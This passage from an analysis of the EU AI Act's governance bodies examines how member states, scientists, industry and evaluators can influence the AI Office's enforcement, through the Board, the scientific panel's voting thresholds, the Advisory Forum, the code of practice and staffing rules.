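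The Board's chair may become more important. The Irish Presidency of the Council chaired the Board's tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board endorsed new rules that day, under which it will elect a chair for two years. One country's representative could then shape the agenda for four times as long as a Council presidency. The published account of the meeting mentions a discussion of AI incidents, but no vote on any company.

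Member states can affect enforcement through the separate Artificial Intelligence Committee, where their representatives can vote against the Commission's drafts. The Commission adopted its regulations on the scientific panel and on evaluations and fines in accordance with the committee's opinion.

A government that wanted longer deadlines or narrower access to models could have argued for them in the committee. But such rules apply to every provider, so the committee is a poor place to seek a favour for one company.

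### The scientific panel

The scientific panel has the strongest formal powers of the advisory bodies, and governments do not choose its members. Candidates applied on their own behalf and could attach a statement from a public authority about their expertise. Stieffatre wrote in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* (2025) that each member state had to nominate one candidate, but the regulation contains no such requirement.

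The Commission had to appoint between one and three nationals of each member state, provided that it could find suitable candidates and cover the necessary fields. All 27 countries have at least one of the 60 seats, according to the Commission's published list. France, Germany and Poland have three each, although France has more than six times as many SNEs at the Commission as Poland. Eleven members come from outside the EU and the European Economic Area, including two each from the United States, Britain and Canada. Based on their listed nationalities, none of those eleven could have joined the AI Office through its 2024 call for SNEs.

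Members serve in a personal capacity. They may not take instructions from anyone, as the Future of Life Institute explains. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A member whose university receives money from a provider may still qualify, but must declare the money.

The panel's votes can set an investigation in motion:

- **Alert:** At least 31 of the 60 members must agree to warn the Office formally that a model may pose a systemic risk. The Office then has two weeks to process the alert and can decide to do nothing.
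- **Request for information:** With the support of at least 20 members, the member in charge of a task (the rapporteur) can ask the Office to demand documents from a company. The Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

If the Office agrees to demand the documents, this procedure lets only the rapporteur and up to two contributors read them, for a limited time. A laboratory or ministry would therefore find it hard to control the panel through a single member, although a persuasive rapporteur could influence the others a good deal.

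The panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-documented example of outside experts contributing to enforcement. The Commission has not published which members proposed which questions, or whether any members have seen the answers.

Even this example shows participation but not bias, because the panel exists to give such advice and the Commission published its contribution. To establish bias, a critic would still have to show that a question was unfair or that an important one was missing.

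The panel's list still included Abate in early November, after the Commission had announced him as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. If the list is up to date, he belongs to both the Office and the body that advises it. This could make cooperation easier, but it makes the panel slightly less independent of the Office.

### The Advisory Forum and the code of practice

Industry can contribute openly through the Advisory Forum. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says the forum's members come from companies, civil society and academia. Some EU agencies and standardisation bodies have permanent seats.

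Robert Kilian, for example, is the chief legal officer of Noxtua, which sells AI for legal work. He represents the German AI Association and its more than 650 member companies, according to Noxtua's *Dr. Robert Kilian appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). He is expected to speak for business on the Forum, but the scientific panel's independence rule would exclude an employee of an AI provider, and his company could not ordinarily lend him to the Office.

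The Forum's co-chair from the commercial side is Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. The other co-chair, from the non-commercial side, is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group.

At the same meeting, on 16 November 2026, the AI Office told the Forum about its enforcement work, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The account does not describe what members heard about individual companies. Members then discussed AI companions and AI agents, which suggests that they can use the Forum to influence general policy and that case files are kept elsewhere.

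Universities can advise the AI Office in more than one way without seconding staff to it. The University of Tübingen, for example, has a professor, Michèle Finck, on the scientific panel, and its institute for AI and law has a place on the Advisory Forum.

Companies had an earlier opportunity to influence enforcement through the code of practice for GPAI models. Lawfare describes the Office's first year as collaborative, with providers and other interested parties helping to develop the code. Under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in companies that sign the code, while those that don't can expect more requests for information. A company that got a requirement weakened during drafting could benefit in every later check.

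This influences the standard itself, so it may matter more than a favour in one case. The searches for SNEs did not cover the drafting records, which are needed to establish who proposed each requirement and whether any SNEs worked on the text.

### Outside evaluators and direct hires

An outside evaluator can have close access to a company's secrets without joining the Office. Under its regulation on evaluations and fines, the European Commission can publish a call for evaluators and keep a list of suitable experts, use the EU's procurement procedures, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

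The independence checks on evaluators cover any owners, managers, staff or resources they share with an AI provider, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. The confirmation for an SNE might miss such institutional links. A university institute could therefore face closer scrutiny when it is contracted for one evaluation than when it lends an expert for four years.

The searches did not cover the AI Office's contracts, so they do not show which firms or institutes have worked for it or on what.

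Direct hires get the same access to a case as SNEs, and they bring habits and friendships from their old workplaces. A former Google engineer may sympathise with Google, or may know where to look for problems. A company that wants a sympathetic contact in the Office is much more likely to find one in a former employee who joined legally and openly than in a seconded one.

Companies also have the least access to the case file. A provider that asks to see the evidence against it cannot obtain the internal documents or correspondence of the AI Board, the Advisory Forum, the scientific panel or national authorities. If a government had pressed the Office to pursue a foreign provider, the provider would probably not find out from the file.
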